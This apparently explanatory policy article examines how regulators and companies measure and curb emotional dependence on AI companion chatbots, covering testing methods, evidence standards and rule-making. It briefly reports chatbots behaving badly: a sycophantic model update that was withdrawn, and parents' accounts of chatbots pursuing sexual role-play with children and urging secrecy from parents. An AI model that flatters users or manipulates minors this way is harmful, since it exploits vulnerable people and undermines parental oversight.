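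China's rules on human-like AI apply to services that simulate human personality and hold sustained emotional interactions with users (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). Providers must submit safety assessments to provincial regulators before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The services may not generate content that triggers extreme emotional responses or promotes harmful habits in minors (Macau Post Daily, 2026, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*).

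The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the earlier draft as a response to addiction and other psychological harms. Under that draft, providers were expected to assess how dependent each user had become. But existing questionnaires have no validated cut-off for dependence, and inferring it from chats alone is even less certain.

The FTC's inquiry could reveal more than any of these laws. The agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they monitor harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, and a similar study of social media took almost four years. In autumn 2026 the agency also opened an investigation into consumer and safety risks at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to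 Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026).

### How AI companies test for emotional reliance

OpenAI announced in a 2025 post on sensitive conversations that it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models. Its staff and outside clinicians defined desirable replies, such as those that encourage real-world relationships. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged 97% of an updated GPT-5 model's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. The clinicians who rated replies across the project's mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points between models may mean little.

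Anthropic's published evidence comes mainly from conversations. Its 2025 study of Claude found that people's language became slightly more positive during supportive conversations, but the company acknowledged that this change could not show lasting benefits. It has also published tests of how Claude handles suicidal users and how often it is sycophantic. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

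Neither company appears to have published a level of emotional reliance at which it would refuse to release a model. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. The promise is sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has kept it without knowing what counts as a problem.

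A company could set a threshold with a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new version is worse than the current one by more than a fixed margin. Finding no significant difference is not enough. In the sample-size formula given earlier, the margin replaces the effect size, and 1.64 replaces 1.96 because the test is one-sided. If the company will accept a rise in dependence of no more than 0.05 standard deviations, it needs 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² / 0.05², or about 4,900 people per arm. The margin has to be small because each new version is compared with the last, so small rises can add up. Ten releases that each raise dependence by 0.04 standard deviations would raise it by 0.4 in total.

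### Whether tests of a model predict effects on people

A score for a chatbot's replies is a surrogate, something researchers measure because the outcome they care about is slow or hard to observe. Medical researchers have learned to distrust surrogates that only seem reasonable. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. The drugs did suppress them, but a randomised trial found that patients taking the drugs were more likely to die.

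Something similar could happen with chatbots. A model that keeps recommending friends and therapists would score well on OpenAI's test, but a lonely user might feel rejected and move to an app with fewer safeguards. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment also peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so a model that shows less of this behaviour on a test may not produce less attachment.

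Researchers would need several randomised trials to validate such a test, with different models and design changes, to check whether changes that improve the score also reduce dependence, and by how much. Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and proposed a set of safety measures for companions, which they describe as an agenda for evaluation, not a validated standard.

Behavioural tests are still useful for rules about how a chatbot behaves. If a law forbids a chatbot to express romantic interest in children, a test only has to show whether the chatbot does so. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, which assesses children's technology, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such findings can show that safeguards fail, but not how many teenagers were harmed.

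### What makes evidence credible to an outsider

Pre-registration matters especially for companies because they run many tests. In 20 independent tests of features that have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64% at the 5% significance level. A company that publishes only the false positive misleads its readers even if it reports that test accurately. Pre-registering a study prevents this only if outsiders can also see the studies that the company registered but never published. A public register of every test with a well-being outcome would solve the problem.

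Independent researchers also need access to usage logs. In the joint project with MIT, OpenAI staff analysed the platform's conversations, so outsiders have to trust their sampling and classifiers. The aggregated audit data in the May draft of Adam's Law would have helped only a little, because studying dependence requires linking each person's use to their later well-being. Researchers could do this with consenting users by sending their analysis code to a secure system at the company and receiving only the results. Even then, privacy is an obstacle. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that monitoring conversations for suicidal thoughts may already lead companies to process and keep sensitive mental health information.

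Company funding or authorship does not make a finding wrong. OpenAI helped run the 28-day ChatGPT trial, yet Shi and colleagues use its results to argue for stricter regulation, including published independent audits and limits on memory in emotional conversations. Papers should state who held the data, who chose the analysis and whether the company could have stopped publication, because these details are more informative than funding or authorship. The same applies to expert reports. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) presents a Stanford report that grew out of a workshop co-organised with Anthropic and attended by staff from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Their knowledge of the products is valuable, but readers should know that they took part.

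Companies also help write the rules. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in California, then halted it after other groups objected. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the legislature used the measure's framework as a starting point for Adam's Law, which OpenAI publicly supported. Despite the partnership, Common Sense Media criticised ChatGPT for Teens a month after the law was signed.

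Finally, a result should hold for models people use now. Because companies keep changing their products, Li and colleagues recommend published records of each version and notices of changes that affect safety. Companies could also keep retired models available to researchers. If a new trial gave a different result, researchers could repeat it with the old model to find out whether the difference came from changes to the model or the first result was due to chance.

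### Acting on weaker evidence or waiting

Supporters of early action can point out that the most serious suspected harms are hard to study in trials, especially among children. The Assembly committee's analysis relies largely on lawsuits and on parents' reports, which 42 state attorneys general collected in a letter to AI companies. Some of the parents' reports describe chatbots pursuing sexual role-play with children or telling them to hide it from their parents. The reports cannot show how common such conversations are, but a randomised trial isn't needed to justify preventing them.

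For harms that develop slowly, Shi and colleagues argue that policy must act before casual emotional support becomes lasting dependence. An article in Just Security goes further and urges the United States to treat emotional dependence as a material risk at every age. Waiting also favours the products companies have already released. A regulator who insists on a trial of the current model will never act if trials take two years and companies replace their models every year.

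The case for waiting is strongest for rules that restrict access. In 2025 California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill to keep minors away from chatbots capable of certain harmful behaviours, because it might have amounted to a total ban. A ban could cut off young people who have not found help elsewhere. *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health* (Moen, 2026) cites a survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and age verification, preferring parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose also fears that the nearly 100 state bills introduced could create a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children.

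Much of this disagreement is about costs. A rule is worth adopting, on average, if:

probability that the harm is real × harm the rule would then prevent > cost of the rule

Suppose a rule would prevent 10 units of harm per user if the danger is real. If the rule causes each user 1 unit of harm through inconvenience, it is worthwhile once the probability of the danger exceeds 10%. If it causes 6 units because people lose something they value, the probability must exceed 60%. Turning off push notifications is probably close to the first case, and banning an adult's long-standing AI companion closer to the second. The evidence on farewells and flattery is already strong enough to justify a company removing both, because users would lose little if the harm turned out to be small.

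The decision to adopt a rule also depends on whether the rule can produce evidence about its own effects. A legislature could require companies to introduce a time limit for a randomly chosen half of eligible accounts six months before the rest, survey both halves and publish the results. It could also make the rule expire unless lawmakers renew it after seeing the results. Adam's Law instead begins for all children on the same day, so researchers will have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as comparing users just under and just over 18. That comparison could show whether the restrictions have an effect together, but not which one is responsible, because the time limits, memory settings and restrictions on flattery all end at 18.
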